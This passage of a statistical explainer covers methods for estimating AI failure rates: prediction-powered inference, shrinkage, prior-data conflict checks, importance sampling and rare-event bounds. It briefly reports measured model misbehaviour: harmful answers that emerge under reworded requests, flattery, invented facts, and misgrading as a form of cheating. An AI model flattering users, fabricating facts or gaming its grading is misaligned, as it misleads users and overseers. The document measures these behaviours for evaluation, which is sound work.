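| Tuned PPI shrunk towards predictions | 8.5 | 3.3 | 0.89 |

Both steps help, but how much each one helps depends on the predictions. With the fine-tuned model, shrinkage cuts the error of tuned PPI by 48% because the average predictions are accurate. For the galaxies, PPI provides most of the gain and shrinkage adds another 13%.

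Neither dataset measures failures of an AI model, though rating products from review text is similar to grading responses with a judge. Li and Ignatiadis don't provide confidence intervals for the shrunken estimates, which they call the natural next step. So an evaluator can't yet use this method alone to show that a rate is below a limit.

### Learning the judge's errors from other tasks

Shrinkage mixes other domains' results into each estimate, which makes it harder to give a valid interval for any single domain. In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) instead assume that a judge makes similar mistakes on related tasks, and use the other tasks to learn how its scores translate into human scores. They then run PPI on the target task with the translated scores. Because the target task's human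 labels correct the result, a poor translation widens the interval but does not bias the estimate, provided λ is fixed in advance.

They prove that the translation helps tuned PPI only if it is curved. Suppose human scores are always half the judge's score plus 0.1. Replacing the judge's scores with the results of this formula leaves their correlation with the human scores unchanged, so the variance at the best λ stays the same. A curve can explain more of the variance. If the judge's raw scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the human scores, they explain 49% of the variance and leave 51%. If a curve explains 60%, only 40% remains, which makes the interval about 11% narrower.

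Subtracting the judge's average bias across all tasks does not help. On its own, it leaves the estimate biased on any task where the judge's bias differs from that average. If each task also gets its own correction, the average cancels out, so subtracting it has no effect.

Emmenegger and colleagues applied the method to answers that three language models gave to 186 questions about the 2024 US presidential election. Each of their 72 tasks was to estimate the average similarity in meaning between a model's answers under two conditions, such as the user description "I am a Democrat" and no description. They collected human scores for 40 pairs of answers per task, with five people rating each pair, and used GPT-5-mini as the judge. They converted the judge's scores to human scores with a curve that never falls as the judge's score rises.

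The shared curve gave narrower intervals than ordinary PPI. A second version, which combines the shared curve with one learned from the target task, gave intervals nearly as narrow only as the number of labels grew. Nobody scored all 186 pairs by hand, so this study cannot show how often the intervals contained the true value.

To check coverage, Emmenegger and colleagues ran the same tasks with GPT-5-mini's scores as the truth and the older GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The shared-curve method had the lowest errors, but every method that tuned λ had poor coverage in small samples. Choosing λ and estimating the variance from the same few labels makes the remaining errors look smaller than they are. Fixing λ at 1 improved coverage and hardly changed the shared-curve method's MSE, so they used that setting for the human data.

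### Smoothing the corrected estimates

Kawano and colleagues combine PPI with the Fay–Herriot model. Their method, prediction-powered smoothing, replaces the direct estimate for each domain in the model with a tuned PPI estimate, using one λ for all domains. Predictions for individual questions can reduce the sampling variance dᵢ, and each domain's average prediction can serve as xᵢ in the regression. An extended version also uses a hierarchy of domains, so that the estimate for a task type draws most on other task types in the same benchmark.

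They tested this on Microsoft's phi-4, using 9,324 questions from five benchmarks, divided into 34 task types. A tenth of the questions is about 27 per task type. They tried three sources of easily obtained information, all from earlier models: the answers of a model specialized in mathematics, the answers of a small general model, and the share of earlier models that answered each question correctly, as a measure of its difficulty. Their correlations with phi-4's own results were 0.31, 0.33 and 0.61, respectively. The table shows the root MSE in percentage points as they added each part of the method.

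| Estimate | Specialist | General model | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8.2 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Shrunk towards a common average | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Starting from tuned PPI | 7.8 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Adding each domain's average prediction | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 |
| Adding the hierarchy of domains | 7.2 | 7.0 | 5.9 |

Shrinking towards a common average barely reduced the error, probably because phi-4's accuracy varies so much between task types that the weight on each direct estimate stays close to 1. The largest gains generally came from the average predictions, which indicate what accuracy to expect in each domain. When the full method used question difficulty, its error with a tenth of the questions was about the same as the direct estimate's error with a fifth, which was 5.6 points.

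The two weak sources predicted single answers about equally well, but the general model was much more useful for predicting domain averages. The specialist did well on mathematics and poorly on following instructions, so its pattern of strengths differed from phi-4's. Evaluators choosing between two judges should therefore compare how well each predicts domain averages, not just single grades. The hierarchy helped most with the specialist, because its errors were similar within each benchmark.

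Ordinary PPI, which skips the tuning, had an error above 10 points with either weak source, worse than ignoring the predictions. Coverage of the 95% intervals was between 93% and 95% for every method. But these figures leave out any domain whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, because its estimated variance was zero. On average, this excluded 0.6 of the 34 domains per sample, and it would happen much more often with ten questions per domain or a model that rarely fails.

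Kawano and colleagues' second test used a tenth of the user ratings in PRISM. GPT-5-nano, acting as the judge, predicted all the ratings for about $6. Its predictions correlated at only 0.40 with individual ratings, but at 0.93 with the domain averages. The table gives the root MSE in rating points, which was 2.51 for the direct estimate.

| Cheap information | Tuned PPI | Smoothing | Smoothing with hierarchy |
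|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 2.42 | 2.25 | 1.94 |
| Judge and facts about the conversation | 2.15 | 1.53 | 1.72 |

Even with twice as many ratings, the direct estimate had an error of 1.68, which was higher than the best method's. Coverage was between 94% and 96% for all the methods. The gains were largest in domains with the least precise direct estimates. In one sample, smoothing cut the average interval width from 15 points to 7 in the least precise quarter of domains. These domains also had some of the lowest satisfaction.

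The facts about the conversation were the length of the reply, whether it answered the opening message, and whether the user picked it over the alternatives. Users gave the replies they picked an average of 82 points and the others 54, so the user's pick probably explains much of the gain. Without such feedback, an evaluator should expect results closer to the first row.

The hierarchy improved the estimates when the judge was the only source but made them worse once the other facts were available. No version was best everywhere, so Kawano and colleagues use design-based cross-validation to choose among them.

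### When the trials are not a random sample

All of these intervals depend on the evaluator knowing each response's chance of selection, and even a small selection bias can make them unreliable. Kawano and colleagues drew biased samples from PRISM in which a reply the user had picked was only 0.54 times as likely to be selected as one the user had rejected. When the sample contained 5% of the replies, the correlation between selection and rating was only about 0.03, and the resulting bias was similar to that of a typical online survey of volunteers. The intervals' coverage still fell well below 95% as the samples grew.

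A calculation with their average ratings shows why more data makes the intervals worse. Suppose users picked 40% of the replies in a domain, so the true average rating is 65.1. In the biased sample, picked replies make up only 26% of the total, so the average is 61.4, or 3.7 points too low. With a standard error of 2.5 points, a 95% interval contains the true average about 68% of the time. Collecting four times as many ratings halves the standard error and lowers coverage to about 15%, because the interval narrows while the bias stays the same.

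PPI hardly helps, because the judge's scores for picked and rejected replies differed by only about 5 points, while the users' ratings differed by about 28. In the example, the judge's scores would therefore correct less than 1 point of the 3.7-point bias. Smoothing cannot remove the bias either if it affects all domains in the same direction, because the common prediction will also be too low.

An evaluator who knows each response's chance of being selected for grading can remove the selection bias by weighting the response by the inverse of that chance, so a response half as likely to be selected counts twice as much. But people often grade a deployed system's responses because of a complaint, an automatic flag or a reviewer's hunch, and then the chances are unknown. Kawano and colleagues point out that evaluators cannot tell from the graded responses alone whether a correction for such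 selection is right, and they recommend drawing a random sample from the start.

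## Rare failures and unusual models

A combined estimate that is accurate on average can be badly wrong for the model being evaluated. The risk is greatest when that model behaves unlike the reference models, or when its failures are so rare that even a small absolute error is many times the true rate.

### An unusual model among ordinary ones

Suppose the reference models fail 2% of the time on average, and the evaluator expresses this as a Beta(2, 98) prior, which counts as 100 earlier trials with two failures. A new model has a true failure rate of 15% and fails 3 of its 20 trials. The blended estimate is (2 + 3) / (100 + 20), or 4.2%. The 95% interval from the updated distribution runs from 1.4% to 8.4%, which excludes the true rate.

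Three failures in 20 is exactly the average result for such a model, so the direct estimate of 15% is correct and the error isn't due to bad luck. The blend is too low because the direct estimate gets a weight of only one sixth.

The same prior works very well for the population it describes. The table shows the root MSE with 20 trials, in percentage points.

| | Direct estimate | Blend |
|---|---|---|
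| Models drawn from the prior | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| A model that fails 15% of the time | 8.0 | 10.9 |

If 99 models come from the prior and one unusual model fails 15% of the time, blending lowers the total squared error over all 100 by 73% but nearly doubles the mean squared error for the unusual model. James and Stein's theorem is about this kind of total, so it can hold even when blending makes the estimate for one model much worse, as long as the combined improvement for the others is larger.

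Combining evidence from more cases can increase the error for a single case. According to Efron and Morris, the James–Stein estimate of one of k quantities can have a mean squared error about k/4 times that of the direct estimate. For the 18 baseball players, the maximum is 4.6 times.

### Limiting how far the estimate may move

Efron and Morris designed limited-translation estimators to protect unusual cases. The statistician calculates the James–Stein estimate but doesn't let it move more than a fixed number of standard errors from the direct estimate. For the baseball data, they derived a limit of 0.68 standard errors. This limit lowers the maximum MSE for one player from 4.6 to 1.52 times that of the direct estimate, and keeps 80% of the expected reduction in total error.

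The limit changes the estimates for seven of the 18 players. James–Stein had moved the estimate for Clemente, the exceptional hitter, by about one and a half standard errors, from .400 to .290. With the limit, his estimate is .351, close to the .346 he hit over the rest of the season. But the limit makes estimates worse for players whose early results were unusual by chance. Munson hit .178 early and .316 over the rest of the season, and the limit lowers his James–Stein estimate from .244 to .218. He had the largest error under every version Efron and Morris tried, and his error was smallest with no limit.

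The total squared error depended on how tight the limit was. The direct estimates had 3.5 times the error of plain James–Stein, 3.9 times that of the version with a looser limit, and 3.0 times that of the version with the 0.68 limit. With only 18 players, one or two of them can easily account for these differences.

An evaluator can apply the same limit to pass/fail trials after using Efron and Morris's transformation. For 3 failures in 20 trials, the limited estimate can't fall below roughly 10%, compared with 4.2% for the unlimited blend. The limit makes the estimate worse when a model with a true failure rate of 2% passes all 20 trials, which happens two thirds of the time. The unlimited blend then gives 1.7%, but the limit keeps the estimate at 0.6%. An evaluator who is mainly worried about underestimating failure rates could limit only downward moves, which would leave the 1.7% unchanged.

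### Checking the prior against the trials

An evaluator can also check whether the trial results are plausible under the prior. In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) say a conflict occurs when the prior puts most of its weight on values that make the observed data surprising. They use the prior to calculate the probability of each possible result, then add up the probabilities of all results no more likely than the observed one. A small total indicates a conflict.

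For a Beta prior, the probability of t failures in m trials is

C(m, t) × B(a + t, b + m − t) / B(a, b)

where C again counts combinations and B is the beta function, which makes the Beta distribution's total probability equal 1. With the Beta(2, 98) prior and 20 trials, the probabilities of zero, one and two failures are 69.1%, 23.6% and 5.8%. Three or more failures have a total probability of only 1.5%, so the observed result would raise a warning at the usual 5% level.

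The check uses the whole distribution of results that the prior predicts, so it allows for noise in the trials. An observed rate far from the prior mean doesn't count as a conflict if so few trials could easily produce it by chance. This also makes the check weak when there are few trials. A model that fails 15% of the time has about a 40% chance of failing at most twice in 20 trials, which triggers no warning. A very wide prior never triggers a warning. Evans and Moshonov show that with a uniform prior on the failure rate, every possible number of failures is equally likely, so none counts as surprising.

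More trials eventually overcome a conflict between the prior and the sampled results, but a prior this strong requires many of them. The blended estimate for the 15% model averages 12.4% after 400 trials and comes within one percentage point of the true rate only after 1,200. The check does help an evaluator decide where to run extra trials. ProEval's abstention rule can give an earlier warning if the target model already has results on other benchmarks.

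### A weaker prior or one with heavier tails

The evaluator could give the prior less weight. Keeping its mean at 2% but counting it as 20 trials instead of 100 raises the estimate for the unusual model from 4.2% to 8.5%. It also raises the root MSE for models drawn from the original prior from 1.3 percentage points to 1.7, because every model's estimate now moves less toward the prior mean.

Pericchi and Pérez (2025), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, argue for using priors with heavier tails, which treat extreme values as less improbable, rather than a wider bell curve. With a bell-curve prior, every estimate moves the same fraction of the way towards the mean, however extreme the case. Widening the curve reduces that fraction for ordinary and exceptional cases alike. With a double-exponential prior, there is a limit to how far an estimate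 can move, much as in Efron and Morris's method. With a Cauchy prior, whose tails are heavier still, the prior's pull weakens as the data conflict more with it, until it hardly affects the estimate.

A simple way to give a prior on failure rates a heavy tail is to mix two priors. The mixture in the last column of the table puts 95% of the weight on Beta(2, 98) and 5% on a uniform distribution, which allows any failure rate. Bayes' rule then updates both the weights and the two distributions.

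| Failures in 20 trials | Direct estimate | Beta(2, 98) | Same mean, worth 20 trials | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 15% | 4.2% | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| 6 | 30% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 31.2% |

With zero or one failure, the mixture gives nearly the same estimate as the original prior. With three failures, it gives a 17% chance that the model is unusual, and its estimate of 6.6% is still far below the true rate of 15%. With six failures, the original prior has almost no effect, and the estimate is pulled only slightly toward 50%, the mean of the uniform part.

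Pericchi and Pérez tested their priors on the 18 baseball players. Compared with James–Stein, a Cauchy prior raised Clemente's estimate from .290 to .314 and lowered the MSE over all players by 5%. Their best model lowered the MSE by 7% but gave Clemente only .291, so the model with the lower average error did worse on the exceptional player. In the journal version (2026), they add that the 80% prediction intervals of the heavy-tailed models contain Clemente's later average, while those of the bell-curve models do not.

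An evaluator who uses a heavy-tailed distribution must also choose what share of models to treat as unusual. That share is 5% in the mixture, and a few dozen reference models provide little evidence about whether it is right.

### When the direct estimate raises false alarms

A defender of blending can reply that most models with a high direct estimate, such as 3 failures in 20 trials, are ordinary models that failed more than usual by chance, and that the blended estimate is closer to the truth for them. Whether this reply is sufficient depends on how the evaluator uses the estimate.

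Suppose an evaluator examines 100 models. Of these, 99 have failure rates drawn from the Beta(2, 98) prior, and one fails 15% of the time. The evaluator runs 20 trials on each model, and the highest failure rate allowed for release is 5%.

| Reason to hold a model back | Ordinary models held back | Chance of holding back the 15% model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate above 5% (two or more failures) | 7.2 | 82% |
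| Conflict with the prior (three or more) | 1.5 | 60% |
| Blend above 5% (five or more) | 0.04 | 17% |

The numbers in the reply are correct. The direct estimate holds back about seven ordinary models for every dangerous one it catches, and roughly 80% of those ordinary models have a true failure rate of 5% or less. The blended estimate avoids these false alarms, but it lets the dangerous model through five times in six.

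If a false alarm only leads to more testing, it does little harm compared with releasing the bad model. The conflict check holds back about two of the 100 models. Testing each of them 100 more times takes about 200 trials, and the bad model would then have about 18 failures in 120. Even blended with the strong prior, its estimated failure rate would be 9.1%. If unusual models are much rarer, say one in 1,000, only about 4% of the models that fail the check are bad, and the reply is stronger. The evaluator would still need only about 15 follow-up tests per 1,000 models.

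Reporting only the blend hides the disagreement between the trials and the prior. For the example, a fuller report would give the three failures in 20 trials, the prior mean of 2%, its strength of 100 trials and the blend of 4.2%. A reader who doubts that the reference models are relevant can then repeat the calculation with less weight on them. According to Becaris Publishing, the FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) similarly tells companies to assess conflict between the prior and the data, and recommends repeating the analysis with other plausible priors and degrees of borrowing.

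### Small absolute errors and large ratios

The opposite problem arises when the target model fails far less often than the reference models. With the same Beta(2, 98) prior and no failures in 500 trials, the blended estimate is 2/600, or 0.33%. If the true rate is 0.01%, the estimate is 33 times too high, but the absolute error is only 0.32 percentage points, which would look excellent in any of the benchmark comparisons.

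The ratio matters when a model handles many requests. At a million requests a day, a failure rate of 0.01% means 100 failures, but the blend predicts about 3,300 and the direct estimate of zero predicts none.

A prior can also be too optimistic. Suppose the evaluator believes that similar models fail once in 100,000 trials and gives this belief the weight of 100,000 earlier trials, using a Beta(1, 99,999) prior. After 500 trials without failure, the estimate is 0.001%, a tenth of the true rate of 0.01%. The absolute error is only 0.009 percentage points, a thirty-sixth of the error in the first example, but most safety evaluators would consider it worse.

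A logarithmic scale measures errors as ratios:

log error = log₁₀(estimate / true rate)

An estimate that is ten times too high has a log error of 1, and one that is ten times too low has a log error of −1. The two examples above have log errors of 1.5 and −1. An estimate of zero has a log error of negative infinity, so a study that averages log errors has to leave out zeros or replace them with a small positive number.

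The direct estimate's error as a fraction of the true rate is

relative standard error = √((1 − p) / (pm))

For small p, this is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes 1,900 trials at a failure rate of 5% and a million at 0.01%. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough requirement of a million samples for an event with a probability of one in 100,000. This would produce about ten failures and a relative standard error of 32%.

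Running more ordinary trials also does little to improve the blended estimate. With the Beta(2, 98) prior and a true failure rate of 0.01%, it takes about 20,000 trials for the average estimate to come within a factor of two of the true rate.

### Sampling where the failure is common

Importance sampling can extend direct measurement to rare failures. The evaluator takes responses from a related model that fails much more often, then corrects for the difference between the two models. For each failing response x, the evaluator calculates how likely each model was to produce it and uses the ratio as a weight:

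estimate = (1/m) × Σ (target's probability of x / related model's probability of x)

The sum covers only failing responses. The estimate is unbiased if the related model can produce every failing response that the target can.

Suppose only one response counts as a failure, and the target gives it 0.01% of the time and the related model 20% of the time. In 500 samples from the related model, about 100 fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.2, or 0.0005, so the target's estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.01%. The relative standard error is 9%. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million trials to match that.

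Real failures take many forms, and the related model may rarely produce some of them. Suppose the target gives failing response A 0.006% of the time and failing response B 0.004% of the time, for a total failure rate of 0.01%. The related model gives A 20% of the time but B only 0.01% of the time. About 95% of the time, B doesn't appear in 500 samples from the related model, and the estimate is around 0.006%, or 40% too low. When B appears once, its weight is 0.4, and the estimate is about 0.086%, nearly nine times the true rate. The estimates average to the true rate over many repetitions, but almost any single estimate is wrong, and the evaluator can't see from the sample that B is missing.

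*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt. It first shows why one answer per prompt is not enough. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, at its most predictable setting, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

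They then compared importance-sampling estimates with direct estimates from 10,000 answers per prompt, measuring the average log error. For five models, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to reach the same accuracy as direct sampling. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. For two other failures, flattering the user and inventing facts, importance sampling was also at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size. The advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer of the two.

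The evidence is weaker for the rarest failures because the 10,000 direct answers are a noisy reference. If the failure probability is one in 1,000, they contain about ten failures, and a count of ten is compatible with true rates from 0.05% to 0.18%. If it is one in 10,000, they contain one failure on average and often none. Angell and colleagues left out prompts with no failures.

An automatic judge can cause a larger error. If it catches every real failure but wrongly fails one acceptable answer in 1,000, a true rate of 0.01% appears as 0.11%. Taking more samples does not correct this. Importance sampling also requires the probabilities that the target model assigns to its responses, and Angell and colleagues' version requires the model's weights. This means an outside evaluator often can't use it.

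Their results also warn against treating one prompt as typical. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the target's safeguards. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. To predict such cases, they use the estimates for tested prompts to calculate the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a failure probability above a threshold:

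1 − (share of prompts at or below the threshold)ⁿ

If 1% of prompts are above a threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts is above it is 63%. The predictions matched the results on held-out rewordings well. But the 7,725 rewordings were split at random, so both parts probably contained versions of the same requests, which makes the test easier than predicting for new requests.

### Extrapolating from common failures

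*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, October 2026) tested an alternative to reweighting. ALE measures the failure rate in a related model and uses the probabilities of the sampled failures to estimate how quickly the logarithm of the rate changes from that model towards the target model. It then extends this trend in a straight line to estimate the target's rate. The method assumes that the trend stays straight, but the related model doesn't have to produce every form of failure.

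ALE was tested on versions of one small model, Qwen3-8B, that wrote short pieces of code with possible security flaws. It estimated 41 failure rates, some as low as a few in 100,000, and 37 of the estimates were within a factor of three of separate direct counts. Each estimate used 1,024 labelled responses, plus unlabelled ones for choosing where to measure. Measuring such rates directly can take hundreds of thousands of responses.

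For 29 of the rates, the model only had to complete a single expression, and failures took one form. ALE was typically wrong by a factor of 1.36 and importance sampling by a factor of 1.19, but importance sampling used about four times as many labels. The other 12 rates were for whole functions, which can fail in several ways. The table shows six of them, with each estimate divided by the direct count, so a perfect estimate is 1. The importance-sampling figures use the same labelled responses as ALE. Coverage is the share of the target's known failures that also appeared in the related model's sample.

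| Direct count | Coverage | ALE's extrapolation | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.019% | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |
| 0.72% | 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 |

With low coverage, importance sampling was up to 77 times too low or 11 times too high, as in the example with responses A and B. Extrapolation was much closer in two of the three low-coverage cases and eight times too low in the third. With high coverage, importance sampling was better. An evaluator can't use coverage to choose between them, because calculating it requires the target's own rare failures. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore report the extrapolation and use importance sampling as a cross-check, since a large gap between the two is a reason to distrust both.

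Some of the direct counts are imprecise too. The 0.010% figure is based on five failures, so its relative standard error is about 45%.

Liu and colleagues' method, Weighted Ensemble, doesn't use a related model. It starts many responses from the target and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in failure, copies some from the groups that seem more likely to fail, and drops some from the common groups. The copies' weights add up to the weight of the group they came from. Suppose 100 unfinished responses each have a weight of 1%, and two seem likely to fail. The method can replace those two with 50 copies that each have a weight of 0.04% and continue separately. If only one copy fails, the estimate is 0.04%, while the smallest nonzero estimate from 100 ordinary samples is 1%. The estimate is unbiased however the responses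 are grouped, but poor grouping makes it noisy.

Importance sampling and Weighted Ensemble both converge on the target model's own failure rate, so an evaluator can use an estimate from either method in place of the direct estimate when blending it with evidence from similar models. The variance of the replacement estimate is not p(1 − p)/m, so the evaluator has to estimate that variance separately.

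### Which bounds hold for the model under test

An evaluator who wants to certify that a failure rate is below some limit needs an upper bound as well as an estimate. The safest bound uses only the target's own trials. If a model has failure rate p, it passes m independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The exact 95% upper bound is the p at which this probability falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or about 3/m

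Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. After 500 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.60%. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a study that found no misgrading, a form of cheating, in 2,800 runs of a version of OpenAI's o4-mini. If those runs were a random sample, the rate could still be as high as 0.11%. When some trials fail, the evaluator finds the bound from the binomial distribution in the same way.

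The exact bound holds at least 95% of the time for every possible failure rate, as long as the trials are random, independent and marked correctly. But showing that a model's failure rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would cost $300,000 at Claude Opus 5.5's $10 per task. Even a model whose true failure rate is half that limit would pass them all only 22% of the time.

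A Bayesian bound can be much lower, but it depends on the prior. The table gives 95% upper bounds for the two main examples, whose true rates are 0.01% and 15%.

| Method | No failures in 500 trials | 3 failures in 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bound from the trials | 0.60% | 34% |
| Bayesian, Beta(2, 98) prior | 0.79% | 7.5% |
| Bayesian, Beta(1, 99,999) prior | 0.003% | 0.008% |

The Beta(2, 98) prior adds two imaginary failures, so its bound for the rare failure is slightly higher than the exact bound. The optimistic prior gives a bound below the true rate, and its bound barely changes even when 3 of 20 trials fail.

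The Bayesian bound is above the true failure rate 95% of the time on average across models drawn from the Beta(2, 98) prior, but its coverage for a single model can be close to zero. For a model that fails 15% of the time, the bound is above the true rate in fewer than one in 1,000 sets of 20 trials.

Empirical Bayes intervals raise the same issue. The usual version assumes that the true values follow a bell curve. Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2020) show in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* that when this assumption is wrong, intervals meant to contain 95% of the true values can contain as few as 74%. They still centre the interval on the blended estimate but widen it to allow for the bias from shrinkage, so that average coverage is at least 95% for any distribution of true values with the measured spread.

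These intervals can still be far shorter than intervals without shrinkage. In an application to the effects of growing up in different parts of the US, they were on average 12% to 25% as long. Armstrong and colleagues argue that researchers who accept worse estimates for some cases in return for a lower average error should accept the same trade for intervals. This makes sense for a report on hundreds of domains, where measured coverage is also an average. The method also assumes that errors in the direct estimates roughly follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for 20 trials with few or no failures.

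An evaluator can't get the same savings while keeping a guarantee for each model. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 1961 result by Pratt, which implies that if a 95% interval has to hold for every possible true value, its expected length can be at most 15% shorter than the ordinary interval's. Shortening it further requires relying on a prior or on an average over cases. With 20 models, average coverage is 95% even if the intervals always contain the true rate for 19 models and never for the last one, which may be the model that fails most.
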